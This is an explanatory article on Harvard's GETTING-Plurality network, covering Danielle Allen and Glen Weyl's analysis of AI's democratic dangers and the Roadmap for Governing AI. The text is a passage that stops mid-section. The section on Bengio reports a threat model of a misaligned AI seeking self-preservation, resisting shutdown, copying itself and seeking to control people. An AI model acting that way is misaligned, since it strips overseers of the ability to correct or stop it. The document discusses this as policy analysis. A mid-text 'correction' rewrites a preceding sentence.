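# The GETTING-Plurality Research Network at Harvard: Governing AI for Democracy

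## The network, its members and the idea of plurality

GETTING-Plurality is a research network at Harvard University that studies how democracies should govern artificial intelligence and other new digital technology, and how they could use the same technology to govern themselves better. The political philosopher Danielle Allen leads it. Its members include philosophers, social scientists, computer scientists, legal scholars and technologists. They write conceptual papers, advise governments and hold workshops.

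GETTING-Plurality is short for Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance through Plurality. The name covers both halves of the network's work, governing technology and using technology to govern. Members use "plurality" to mean the view that intelligence is spread across many different people and groups, and that technology should help them cooperate instead of replacing them.

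### From the Safra Center to the Allen Lab

The network began at Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, which Allen then directed. The Center's launch announcement, *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality*, has no date, but the Center's news on 3 April 2023 included the launch among its recent activities.

The founders wrote that AI and decentralized social technologies had brought society to a "constitutional moment", a point at which technology shifts the ground under political institutions so far that people have to rebuild them. They saw a chance to undo old injustices and concentrations of power, and also a risk of catastrophe and exploitation at least as bad as anything in the twentieth century. They named four areas of work:

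- the ethics and governance of generative foundation models, the large general-purpose models that produce text, images and other content;
- digital tools for fairer ownership and governance;
- strategies for US agencies, multinational agencies and regulators around the world, both for using new technology and for governing it;
- "next-generation deliberation", or new ways for people to reason and decide together.

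Allen's term at the Safra Center ended in mid-2023. According to her Harvard CV, she has directed the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, part of the Kennedy School's Ash Center, since that year. The network had moved there with her by January 2024, when *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) placed it in the Lab.

Allen no longer runs the Safra Center, though the philosophy department's profile of her, Harvard University's *Danielle Allen*, still lists her as director. According to the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *2022-2023 Annual Report* (2023), Eric Beerbohm, a professor of government, succeeded her on 1 July 2023. Allen's own page, also Harvard University's *Danielle Allen*, gives the same year for the end of her directorship. She now holds a university professorship and directs both the Allen Lab and Democratic Knowledge Project-Learn, a civic education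 programme at the Graduate School of Education.

### Who belongs to it

In late November 2026 the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation's *Technology & Democracy* page listed Allen and Sarah Hubbard, the Lab's associate director for technology and democracy, at the head of the network, followed by 27 members and three graduate students. From February 2024 to January 2026 the page also listed Allison Stanger, a professor of international politics at Middlebury College, as co-director. The best-known members are probably Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research who founded the RadicalxChange Foundation, and the security expert Bruce Schneier. Other members include Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Aviv Ovadya, who writes on democratic processes for steering AI. The network also has members at Meta's AI research laboratory, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase,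 the Santa Fe Institute and a number of universities.

Membership is a loose affiliation, and a much smaller group, some of whom have left, wrote the papers that define the network. Divya Siddarth, who co-wrote both of the early papers on plurality, is now an alumna. So is Saffron Huang, with whom she founded the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into AI development. Another former member, Zoë Hitzig, is a research scientist at OpenAI.

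Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, is not on the list, though Tang has written a book with Weyl and joined Stanger in arguing for a change in US platform law.

### The case against autonomous AI

The idea of plurality is older than the network. In December 2021, *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) attacked what it calls "actually existing AI". It objects to the aim of building autonomous machines that match and then surpass human intelligence in general, not to particular techniques such as deep learning. Its seven authors included Allen, Weyl, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan.

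The argument starts from the leading laboratories' stated goals. OpenAI wanted "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" to benefit everyone. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wanted to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Siddarth and colleagues see two commitments in these goals, competition with humans and autonomy from them, and argue that a third, centralization, follows in practice. If a machine is judged by what it does without people, its builders have reason to invest ever more capital in it and involve ever fewer people. Their example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which by their count had $1 billion from Microsoft and a staff of about 150 behind it. They put the ratio of money to staff at roughly that of Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975.

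Their evidence of harm is mostly economic. In earlier work, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo split technology's effect on labour's share of income into displacement, where machines take over tasks, and reinstatement, where technology creates new tasks for people. In the United States the two roughly balanced between 1947 and 1987. In later decades displacement exceeded reinstatement, and Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality to automation. This is serious evidence about automation but weaker evidence about AI because, as the paper concedes, the automation of that period did not rely on the tools now called AI. The paper links that automation to AI through a robotics tradition that grew out of earlier AI research.

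On the political side, Siddarth and colleagues blame social media feeds that maximize engagement for feeding polarization and, at the extreme, for helping to fuel genocide in Myanmar. They reject the objection that the profit motive is the culprit and that better incentives would put the same algorithms to better use, because clicks and engagement are poor measures of profit as well. Firms use them because they are easy to measure, they argue, and the habit of treating every problem as optimization comes from the AI research programme. I find this only half convincing, though the evidence doesn't settle the question, because a firm pursuing profit may well use a crude measure when it lacks a good one.

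*Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above came out garbled. It should read: "The reply is only half convincing, because a firm in pursuit of profit may well settle for a crude measure when it lacks a good one."*

They consider human parity a bad target because a machine about as good as a person takes that person's job and adds little output, which does workers the most harm for the least gain. A machine far below that level replaces nobody. One far above it, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, does what people could not do and makes medical researchers more productive.

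Siddarth and colleagues argue against autonomy on the grounds that human intelligence is itself social, since people reason, remember and invent through conversation and institutions. A system that pursues a fixed goal by itself is also prone to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimizes for it. AI safety researchers share this worry and try to give autonomous systems better goals, whereas Siddarth and colleagues would rather build limited systems that stay embedded in human institutions. They object to centralization with the old argument against central planning, that a small group cannot take in what people on the ground know, so it optimizes for something narrow and fails.

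They call the alternative "digital plurality", which has three commitments. Complementarity means that technology adds to what people and institutions already do. Participation means that people help to set goals as well as reach them. Mutualism means that many different technologies build on one another. Much of the support for this approach is historical. J. C. R. Licklider funded the forerunner of the internet in pursuit of "man-computer symbiosis", and in 1968 Douglas Engelbart demonstrated windows and the mouse as ways to augment human intellect. Later examples are Wikipedia and eBird, where birdwatchers have uploaded over a billion records.

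The authors consider work on AI ethics and safety valuable but insufficient. They write that it cannot fix the underlying problem, just as a more diverse aristocracy could not have fixed the injustice of Old Regime France.

Five years on, the paper's technical argument looks weaker than its political one. The paper called the vision of general machine intelligence implausible and said different structures would excel at different tasks, yet single general-purpose models now write software, do mathematics and hold conversations. Its warning about concentrated power does not depend on the technical doubts, and is stronger if the machines work. The paper also acknowledges that there is no empirical measure of what pluralist technologies, its proposed alternative, achieve together.

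### Taiwan and the wider programme

Their most ambitious example is Taiwan, where Tang and g0v, a collective of civic hackers, built tools for public consultation that grew out of the Sunflower Movement, a student-led protest for a more open government. Siddarth and colleagues report that more than half of the country's 24 million people had taken part in two platforms, vTaiwan and Join. The figure dates from 2021, combines the two platforms, and does not separate people who deliberated at length from people who clicked once. It also does not show how often the government acted on the result. In a smaller case that is easier to check, thousands of citizens and businesses pooled readings from their own air sensors, which gave a better picture than centralized sensors did.

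vTaiwan has used Pol.is, an open-source tool for large consultations. Participants post short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on those of others, but cannot reply to them. The software groups people who vote alike and then picks out statements that win support across the groups. This is plurality in a concrete form: the machine finds common ground, and people supply both the opinions and the decision.

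The word "plurality" is a retort to the "singularity", the moment when machine intelligence is supposed to surpass people. Tang wrote "The Plurality is here" in lines that Siddarth and colleagues reprint. Weyl and Tang later titled a book *Plurality*, and Weyl spoke at a network event named after its subtitle, the Ash Center's *The Future of Collaborative Technology and Democracy*.

### Five values for decentralized technology

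*How AI Fails Us* is stronger on what to avoid in a new technology than on how to judge one. Allen, Frankel and colleagues (2023) try to supply a standard for judging one in *Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies*. The Ash Center calls this the network's "foundational white paper" on the page for *Putting Flourishing First*, the Center's shorter brief on the same ideas. The white paper covers blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, and the Fediverse, a set of social networks that run on many independent but connected servers.

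The paper is based on power-sharing liberalism, Allen's theory that justice requires a share in governing as well as private freedom. It uses the theory to derive five values, which it does not present as a complete list, and pairs each with an ideal that blockchain developers already hold.

| Value | Meaning | Developers' ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Non-domination | Nobody lives under another's arbitrary power, even power that the other holds in reserve. | Trustlessness |
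| Self-determination | People and communities run their own affairs and take part in public decisions on equal terms. | User control, sovereignty |
| Egalitarian pluralism | People with different ideas of a good life and community have equal standing to pursue them. | Decentralization |
| Connective and coordinating capacity | People form ties across social divides and can turn those ties into joint action. | Coordination without middlemen |
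| Collective ownership | People own together the assets that shared governance needs, as citizens own their legislatures and courts. | Ownership, regenerative economies |

Allen elsewhere calls the first value "difference without domination," meaning that people remain different, but their differences do not give some of them power over others.

The pairs do not match well, as Allen and colleagues acknowledge. A trustless blockchain keeps accurate records without anyone relying on a particular person's good faith, but it cannot stop fraud or exploitation in the economy around it. Allen and colleagues also doubt that a society should want to design away trust in institutions. Similarly, decentralizing a network does not necessarily decentralize society.

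They borrow "prudent vigilance", an approach to decisions under uncertainty, from a US presidential commission that reported on synthetic biology in 2010. The approach falls between halting a technology until its makers show it is safe and allowing it until someone shows it is harmful. Developers should state their goals, set up oversight of the experiment, publish failures as well as successes, and arrange democratic supervision with public authorities.

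The paper applies this framework to DAOs, online organizations that run partly on software rules and usually give one vote per coin. It calls that default a recipe for "runaway plutocracy" and says a holder of 51% of the votes may be able to expropriate everyone else. It recommends trials of other voting rules, non-transferable tokens and reputation scores. Reputation scores are useful only if others can see them, which reduces privacy. The framework gives limited help with this conflict. It calls for looking first for designs that serve all the values at once and then debating trade-offs, but it has no rule for settling the debate.

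The paper presents AI as a reason for urgency, arguing that if machines can forge documents and imitate people, societies will need better ways to verify who and what is genuine.

### Partners, funders and independence

The first partners included Microsoft Research; the Plurality Institute and RadicalxChange, both of which Weyl founded; and the Collective Intelligence Project, which Siddarth and Huang founded. The partnerships therefore partly formalize ties that members already had.

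Project Liberty, which the businessman Frank McCourt launched in 2021 to promote a more responsible internet, is interested in decentralized social media, but its documented tie at Harvard is with the Berkman Klein Center rather than the network. In October 2023 the Project Liberty Institute announced that it would support the center's Applied Social Media Lab, and Project Liberty lists the center's director, Jonathan Zittrain, among its people. Project Liberty (2023) named Stanford, Georgetown and Sciences Po as the institute's founding partners. Neither the network's launch announcement nor *GETTING-Plurality Research Network*, a page from Lazar's research group, MINT, lists Project Liberty as a partner, and the Roadmap does not list it as a funder. Two network members, Ovadya and Manon Revel, have Berkman Klein affiliations, but these do not establish a link between the network and Project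 Liberty.

In the Roadmap's preprint, Allen and colleagues thank the Omidyar Network Fund, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the accounting and consulting firm EY, Microsoft, and the Ash Center itself for supporting the network, but they do not state the amounts.

Microsoft matters most here, because it sells AI and has invested heavily in OpenAI. It is a funder and a partner, and it employs Weyl and Nick Pyati, who works in strategy. Kinney Zalesne, a co-author of the Roadmap, formerly co-headed its corporate strategy. Siddarth listed a Microsoft affiliation on both early papers, and a former member, Shrey Jain, works at Microsoft Research. Yet the preprint's disclosure is thin for a paper on how governments should regulate AI. It gives "Not applicable" for competing interests, and its note on Zalesne mentions only her membership of the network.

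There is some evidence of independence from Microsoft. *How AI Fails Us* called Microsoft's investment in OpenAI perhaps the most extreme example of centralization, and stated in the same sentence that Microsoft employed some of its authors. But that paper came out before the network existed, and a general attack on concentrated power harms a company less than a specific rule that binds it. The ties are no reason to dismiss the network's arguments, but they are a reason to look hard at its policy advice wherever a proposal would help or burden Microsoft.

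## Danielle Allen and Glen Weyl on the dangers of generative AI

In March 2023, as the network was getting under way, Allen signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, as did Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on any model more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to stop.

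### What Allen wanted from a pause

The signatories warned of propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace humanity. Allen talked mostly about politics and work. GBH's *Harvard professor says government should pause scary development of artificial intelligence* (2023) summarizes her appearance on the television programme *Greater Boston*, where she said that AI could impersonate anyone with a digital footprint and that technology workers could expect layoffs. She also said that a world already "drowning in misinformation" would soon have more of it.

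Allen (2023) gave a fuller argument in her Washington Post column of 26 April, *The next level of AI is approaching. Our democracy isn't ready*. She began with the damage social media had already done. The designers of the US Constitution had expected distance to keep dangerous factions apart, but social media let people with extreme views find one another and organize. Work on a replacement for that safeguard, such as ranked-choice voting, had barely begun. She argued that generative AI would now help bad actors spread misinformation faster, through institutions that were already weak.

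She also thought it was time to regulate "an intelligence that functions in ways we cannot predict". But she argued that machines could already do part of the work of lawyers and programmers, and that the near-term harms were clear enough to act on regardless of that unpredictability or of whether GPT-4 showed the "sparks" of general intelligence that some Microsoft researchers saw in it.

In a passage that Digby's Blog reprints in *Untouched by human hands*, Allen called for governments to set the pause through a global convention and use it as "a breather for some collective learning". She asked for public funding for outside auditors to find out what models can do and what data they take in, and for faster work on technical standards. She also proposed "compute governance", which would regulate the energy behind the computing power that large models need, much as states regulate access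 to uranium. The letter's signatories mainly wanted laboratories and independent experts to write safety protocols. Allen added that democracies should practise with the new tools, for instance by using AI to improve the public comments that the US Commerce Department was then collecting on AI rules.

The laboratories did not pause their work. In November 2023, Allen told an audience at Rutgers University that developers should build technology that is "human complementing, not human replacing", according to The Daily Targum's *What is at stake with AI* (2023).

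### Two dangers that pull against each other

Allen and Weyl (2024) turn Allen's concerns into a theory in *The Real Dangers of Generative AI*, an essay in the January issue of the *Journal of Democracy*. They describe two dangers, "collapse" and "singularity".

Collapse is the loss of democratic control over basic functions of the state. Democracy depends on the state being able to identify its citizens and on citizens being able to form opinions from shared information. If deception destroys these conditions, the institutions that depend on them fail and chaos follows. Allen and Weyl use "singularity" to mean the concentration of power beyond the control of any electorate. That power may go to investors, engineers, an authoritarian state or a machine that nobody controls.

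The simplest remedy for either danger, collapse or concentrated power, makes the other worse. Governments could prevent collapse by taking control of the technology or slowing it down, but Allen and Weyl argue that this too would concentrate power, partly by giving authoritarian states the technical lead. A rapid, free release of open-source models would spread power more widely, but it would also give everyone the means to deceive. Authoritarian states have an easier task because they only need to avoid chaos, while democracies must also avoid concentrating power.

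This argument is surprising because Allen had publicly defended a pause nine months earlier. The two positions are compatible if the pause binds every country, as her global convention would have done, because then no country gains a lead. But the essay does not distinguish between a global pause and a partial one, and it does not mention the letter.

### From cheap deception to collapse

To explain how collapse could happen, Allen and Weyl draw on work by Shrey Jain, Zoë Hitzig and Pamela Mishkin, who treat impersonation, misinformation and loss of privacy as one problem, in which information is separated from the context that gave it meaning. Generative models make this problem worse because they gather information and present it again quickly and convincingly.

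Identity is the clearest case. A state recognizes a person by what the person is (a fingerprint), has (a passport) or knows (a secret). Generative models are unlikely to do much harm to fingerprints or to physical keys that nobody can copy. Documents are more exposed, because imitations keep getting better and cheaper to make. Officials will then rely more on secrets, but a model can infer many of these, such as the name of someone's primary school, from scraps of public information. Once anyone can use such a model at low cost, few facts will still work as passwords. Elections also depend on verifying identity, since nobody can vouch for a count if someone can fabricate voters and their records.

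Generative AI undermines privacy in a similar way. A good intelligence analyst could always have worked out most of what people consider private, but people were protected because such analysts are rare and expensive. Generative models remove that protection. Opposition groups have the most to lose because they need to make plans out of the government's sight.

Allen and Weyl think the damage to shared understanding may be even worse. Citizens who act together need some common facts, values and ways of analysing a problem, and content made for each individual could leave people with little information in common. They illustrate this with Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, in which the lower classes get absorbing personal entertainment while the elite all read the same printed newspaper and can therefore still coordinate. They offer no data on whether personalized content has this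 effect, which makes this argument much weaker than their argument about identity.

### From investment to concentrated power

In *How AI Fails Us*, Allen, Weyl and their co-authors argued that trying to build a single superior intelligence tends to centralize power. Allen and Weyl's 2024 essay adds that OpenAI had a few hundred employees and tens of billions of dollars from Microsoft and other investors. One training run for GPT-4 reportedly cost at least $100 million. Allen and Weyl compare the company with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb on a similar budget in real terms but with over a thousand times as many workers and at least a hundred times as many core scientists and engineers. The Manhattan Project also had a single purpose and closed once it was achieved, whereas OpenAI wants its technology in most of the economy for the long term.

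The comparison is a little unfair. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran its plants, while the count for OpenAI leaves out the people who make its chips and run its data centres.

The small staff matters because its members decide how the models behave. Allen and Weyl point out that even a dictator has to work through layers of officials, whereas a model's developers can act almost directly. A technology designed to outperform people at most paid work would also further reduce labour's share of national income, which has fallen by about 10% in most advanced countries since its peak in the 1970s. Finally, a few consumer products through which millions of people get their information are convenient choke points for an authoritarian government.

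The abstract also lists "race dynamics" as a cause, though the body of the essay discusses racing less than money. Its main point about racing is that fear of authoritarian rivals gives democracies a reason to tolerate large, fast-moving developers at home.

### The proposed remedies

Allen and Weyl reject several partial answers. "Retreat" means relying less on digital communication and more on meeting in person, which leaves the digital world to authoritarians. "Containment" means detecting and labelling machine-made content, usually with watermarks. Containment works against malicious users only if nearly every country adopts it, and the rules tend to favour a few large companies. Competition policy and support for open-source models could disperse power, but they might also weaken developers in democratic countries against those in authoritarian ones, or hasten collapse.

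Allen and Weyl prefer "mobilization", the use of generative models and modern cryptography to strengthen democratic institutions. They apply it to identity, media and political voice.

Allen and Weyl use the US Social Security number as a cautionary example of an identity system. Its designers meant it only for running Social Security, as a concession to Republicans who opposed a national identity number. But organizations came to use it widely, and people now hand it over too often for it to stay secret. A zero-knowledge proof would let someone prove that they are over 18 without revealing anything else. Secure multiparty computation would let several agencies calculate a joint result without sharing their data. Estonia already runs its public services online through a common system, with legal penalties for anyone who misuses the data.

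For media, Allen and Weyl want governments to support tools that bring out agreement between opposing groups, as they do parks and libraries. Besides vTaiwan and Pol.is, they cite the social network X's Community Notes, which highlights comments that users with different viewpoints rate as helpful. They admit that these systems are immature and assume good faith, which probably won't hold as more people use them.

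Political voice is the hardest of the three because people in office will defend the present arrangements. Allen and Weyl would therefore start in towns and outside government, including at AI companies. Anthropic used Pol.is to collect public views for the written principles that guide its model Claude, and the resulting model showed less bias against disabled people. Allen and Weyl suggest that models could eventually talk with very large numbers of citizens and act as interactive advisers on public questions. They leave open how much people should trust such advisers, and how groups that a model identifies should share representation with geographical districts.

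These remedies suit collapse better than singularity. A cryptographic proof directly addresses a forged identity. To counter concentrated power, Allen and Weyl rely heavily on companies that choose to consult the public, and they are reassured that OpenAI and Anthropic were hybrids that did not simply seek profit. But a company can ignore a consultation or stop holding one. Weyl worked for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. The essay criticizes the concentration that this investment produced but proposes no limit on it.

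### Bengio's different fear

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, signed the same letter. He wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he would probably not have signed it a year earlier, and that the field's unexpected acceleration had changed his mind. The *Journal of Democracy* published his account of the danger in September 2023, four months before Allen and Weyl's essay came out.

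In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) is most afraid of "rogue AI", a powerful system that pursues harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them. In his scenario, disaster begins with misalignment, the gap between what people want from a system and what it optimizes. Even a small gap can produce unintended goals such as self-preservation, which helps a system achieve almost any other goal. A system that seeks to preserve itself will resist being switched off. It might copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and, in the worst case, try to control or eliminate people. Bengio also fears criminals and terrorists who deliberately use AI to do harm, for example by designing bioweapons.

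Bengio asks governments for regulation, safety research, and a "Plan B" in case the first two fail. Under this plan, a group of democracies would fund a network of independent nonprofit laboratories to build safe AI systems that can defend humanity against rogue ones. The laboratories would share results with one another but otherwise keep much of the work secret. Their rules would forbid any use of the technology for military or economic dominance.

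He agrees with Allen and Weyl on more than this plan suggests. He too thinks that competition between companies and between countries pushes safety aside, and that control of superhuman AI by a few people would contradict democracy. He even warns that licensing and limits on open-source models could concentrate power. His defence of democracy resembles the case for plurality. He argues that a democracy makes fewer confident mistakes than a dictator because it weighs many interpretations of the world instead of acting on one.

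Allen and Weyl disagree with Bengio mainly about whether a runaway machine is a separate problem. They see it as another form of singularity, and think life under a self-aware machine would differ little from life under a small ruling elite. Bengio could answer that the difference matters a great deal for prevention, because a misaligned system may pursue a different goal even if citizens deliberate well and choose a good one. Mobilization would also give models a larger role in identity checks and public debate, where a system that deceives people could do the most damage.

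Allen and Weyl could fairly reply that Bengio's plan comes very close to what they mean by singularity, because it puts the most powerful AI in existence in the hands of a few experts who work in secret. Several laboratories in several countries are safer than one, but voters cannot judge research they are not allowed to see. Allen and Weyl, however, offer no method for controlling a misaligned system, and Bengio does not explain in detail how the public would control his laboratories.

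### What later events suggest

The 2024 elections were an early test of the fear of collapse. *Os reais perigos da IA para a democracia* (Jackson and Woolley, 2026), the Portuguese translation of another *Journal of Democracy* essay, describes chatbots that imitated politicians, fake news sites full of machine-written articles, and videos in which dead leaders endorsed candidates. Yet it concludes that events supported the sceptics, who had said that cheap content would not help propagandists much. The internet was already saturated, and persuading people of what they already believe takes no advanced technology.

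That is a judgement on one year, not a measurement, and it has little bearing on the parts of the theory about identity systems and private information. One of Jackson and Woolley's other examples is closer to what Allen and Weyl feared. In 2017 a US regulator received 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal "net neutrality" rules. About a third came from automated accounts that telecommunications companies had created, and another third came from a single computer science student. The consultation broke down before generative AI existed, so the technology is not the root of the problem, but it makes the trick easier to repeat. The episode also complicates Allen's hope that AI would improve public comments.

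Jackson and Woolley worry more about slower changes. They expect AI to widen inequality and draw readers away from news organizations, while a few companies gain control over what people learn. They have shifted their emphasis from collapse towards singularity.

The evidence for concentration is stronger. In 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the dominant models came from companies like Anthropic and OpenAI and "a tiny handful" of others. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that in April of that year Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos model because of its hacking ability and gave early access to selected corporations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could prepare defences. Anthropic faced almost exactly the dilemma in the essay. An open release would have helped attackers, but the restriction left a private company to decide who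 got protection first.

Government ownership would not necessarily solve the problem. Senior Trump administration officials have reportedly discussed taking stakes in major AI companies, according to *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a June 2026 issue of the newsletter Transformer. Such stakes might give the public a share of the profits, but they would also combine state and corporate power, and Allen and Weyl had warned about unaccountable power of both kinds.

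Still, singularity in the strong sense has not arrived, because the leaders are a handful of rivals that don't act as one. Cheaper methods could also weaken them. Clark quotes the AI company Noeri, which reports that a small model directing a team of others can beat the leading models at far lower cost.

### When is AI "undemocratic"?

People who call for democratic control of AI may disagree about what democracy is for. The blogger Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, shares the worry about concentrated power but thinks that many critics use "undemocratic" for whatever they dislike. He distinguishes pluralist democracy, which lets people with different values live together, from a homogenizing kind that imposes the majority's values on everyone. If a town that is 80% Catholic votes on every building, its Muslims may never get a mosque. Similarly, about a quarter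 of Americans say they use chatbots every day, and critics who insist that "no one is asking for" data centres leave them out of "the people".

Allen and Weyl are on the pluralist side of this line, and Masley does not name them as targets. But his argument poses a problem for their complaint that a small, mostly white, secular and American group of engineers shapes the models. He writes that a model reflecting the median American would be unsure about evolution and much more conservative than most people who call for democratic AI expect. He also recalls Google's attempt at an outside ethics board, which lost about half of its nine members within a week after protests over the inclusion of the head of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

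Pol.is partly avoids the problem because it looks for common ground. It is less useful where there is none, and someone still has to choose the question and decide what to do with the answer.

### Allen's views in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Allen had a concrete example of the concentration she feared. DOGE, the cost-cutting effort that Musk led for the Trump administration, was closing federal agencies and laying off staff. In a speech about DOGE in Paris that year, summarized in the Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing*, she attributed it to a "neoreactionary" vision in which talented technologists deserve unchecked power and corporate states replace nations. In the rival vision, which she labelled "effective altruism or synthetic technocracy", companies keep control of the technology while the state supports the people displaced by it, for instance with a universal basic income. She offered plurality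 as the alternative to both.

The second label is misleading because effective altruism usually refers to a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members work on the catastrophic risks that concern Bengio, and the summary of the speech does not address their arguments about losing control of AI. Later that year, in the Harvard Kennedy School conversation *AI can make governing better instead of worse*, Allen repeated that there is no "singular intelligence" for machines to surpass, but she also wanted the federal government to license the leading AI firms.

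Allen's most recent full statement is in Gultasli's *Prof. Allen*, a 2026 interview for the European Center for Populism Studies. She keeps the two dangers from the 2024 essay but changes her emphasis. She now expects people to distrust what they see online and rely on those they know, so collapse looks less like mass deception and more like people trusting fewer others. She is also blunter about concentration, calling for "another era of trust-busting". The essay had treated competition policy as inadequate, partly because it might weaken democracies against authoritarian rivals. She does not repeat that objection in the interview, although she welcomes Europe's efforts to build up its own technology companies.

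Allen also proposes a "bill of rights against the powers of AI" to spell out how existing freedoms apply under AI surveillance. But she told Gultasli that a search for the right regulation starts "at the wrong level". She argues that Americans first need to reduce the influence of money in politics and restore voting rights, because otherwise the technology companies' allies will write the rules. This is a sensible account of why good proposals fail in Congress, but such reforms are slow, and she says in the same interview that the technology's speed worries her most.

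Allen would evaluate new technology by whether it strengthens or weakens human judgment. She calls how to measure this a hard question and does not answer it.

Others have renewed the call to slow down. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. In June 2026 Transformer reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. Allen does not discuss slowing or halting AI in the 2026 interview, and Gultasli did not ask her about it. The 2024 essay's warning that slower development could itself concentrate power remains the closest thing to a later position.

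## The Roadmap for Governing AI

In their essay, Allen and Weyl describe two dangers but say little about which public bodies should deal with them. *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, which Allen and five co-authors released as a preprint in the same month, January 2024, is the network's main attempt to answer that question. The journal *AI and Ethics* published it a year later, with Omoaholo Omoakhalen as a seventh author. The abstract of the journal version gives the number of recommendations as 17, while the preprint lists 16. It also gives more prominence to the paper's political theory, which Allen and colleagues now present as the framework that gives humanity "its best chance" of enjoying AI's benefits while avoiding its dangers.

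Allen and colleagues criticize existing AI governance as "reactive, punitive, status-quo-defending". When they surveyed it in late 2023, the EU was sorting uses of AI by risk, the UK relied on its existing regulators, and Japan had no binding rules specific to AI. President Biden had just issued an executive order that combined safety with national security and economic competitiveness. Allen and colleagues think such rules help protect individual rights but offer little guidance on what a society should want technology to achieve.

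### Power-sharing liberalism

Their guidance comes from Allen's 2023 book *Justice by Means of Democracy*. Negative liberties, such as freedom of conscience, protect a person from interference. Positive liberties, such as the rights to vote and hold office, let a person take part in governing. Under power-sharing liberalism, a just society may not trade away either kind. *Justice by Means of the Administrative State*, a law review essay on the book, calls both kinds "non-sacrificeable."

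Allen argues mainly against John Rawls, the leading liberal philosopher of the twentieth century. His difference principle permits inequalities of wealth or status only if they benefit the worst-off. According to a review in Commonweal, Allen thinks Rawls sacrifices political equality, and the value of political participation for its own sake, to economic redistribution. A government of kindly experts would fall short by her standard even if it made everyone comfortable. Rawls's defenders can answer that he ranked equal political liberties above the difference principle. The remaining disagreement is largely about why those liberties matter, since Allen values a share in power as part of a good life as well as a means to fair treatment.

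She applies the theory to American politics in *For True Freedom, We Need Power-Sharing Liberalism*, published in The New Republic. She starts from the sociologist Robert Michels's argument, made in the early twentieth century, that every organization tends toward rule by a small elite. She counts the technology leaders around AI among today's elites, but she also blames party primaries. In 2018 Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, won his party's nomination in an uncompetitive district with votes from about 3% of its electorate. This diagnosis explains why a paper on AI recommends new voting systems.

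The law review essay notes that Allen's book leaves many institutional details to trial and error and suggests that healthy legislatures could achieve her vision. The Roadmap relies much more on government agencies, which voters control only indirectly.

### From flourishing to democracy

The Roadmap condenses the theory into four propositions:

1. Technology ought to advance human flourishing.
2. Flourishing requires individual autonomy, which includes both negative and positive liberties.
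3. Autonomy requires the values of democratic governance.
4. Autonomy requires a material basis.

For Allen and colleagues, the first means that consumer demand is a sufficient reason for a technology only when the risks are minimal. When the risks are greater, a company has to answer to everyone its product affects.

The third proposition is the most open to dispute. Allen and colleagues argue that people live under rules that societies make, so they can be autonomous only if they have a chance to help shape those rules. But one voter among millions has almost no influence on them, and those who lose a vote live under rules that others chose. Individual autonomy and collective self-government seem to be different goods, and a person could have much of one and little of the other. Allen could reply that a ruler who grants private freedoms can also withdraw them, so people without power are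 never secure in their freedom. This is a good argument for democracy, but it supports democracy only as a safeguard for autonomy, and she wants to claim more than that.

The reply also borrows from a rival account of freedom. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that republican liberty, or freedom from domination, is a key tool for understanding what AI threatens. On this view, the companies behind AI can make people less free just by having power over them, even if they never interfere. The Roadmap is compatible with this idea, because non-domination is one of the network's five democratic values, but its propositions rely on the older division between negative and positive liberties.

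Other liberals may object to an earlier step, the appeal to flourishing itself. Political liberals think a state should justify its policies on grounds that citizens with different ideas of a good life can all accept. Place points out in *Can Political Liberals Have a Coherent Position on AI and Work?* that this rules out many common criticisms of AI in the workplace. The same objection applies to the fourth proposition. The Harvard Gazette's *Danielle Allen thinks our democracy needs renovation* (2023) describes Allen's material basis as including affordable healthcare, cheap housing and energy, and good jobs. The Roadmap insists on the jobs because people should have a place in production as well as an income. Someone who would happily take the income and free time without the job has a different idea of a good life. Allen's better defence is that workers whom an economy needs have the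 power to bargain, while people who live on transfers depend on whoever pays them.

*What does safe responsible AI really mean*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, is one of the few outside assessments of the preprint. The firm welcomes the broader view of risk and opportunity but says the paper's principles can be as "vague and elusive" as the ones it criticizes. That seems right about the propositions, which would give little help to a regulator deciding whether a companion chatbot advances the flourishing of lonely people. The recommendations are more specific, but many of them, such as better security testing, would make just as much sense to someone who rejected the theory.

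Allen also presented the paper at a network workshop, where Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who works on the ethics of science and technology, commented on it. The Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality — “A Roadmap for Governing AI”* has video of the session.

### Capability risk and interaction risk

The Roadmap's most useful idea is probably its distinction between harm from what an AI system does (capability risk) and harm from how its use affects people and institutions (interaction risk).

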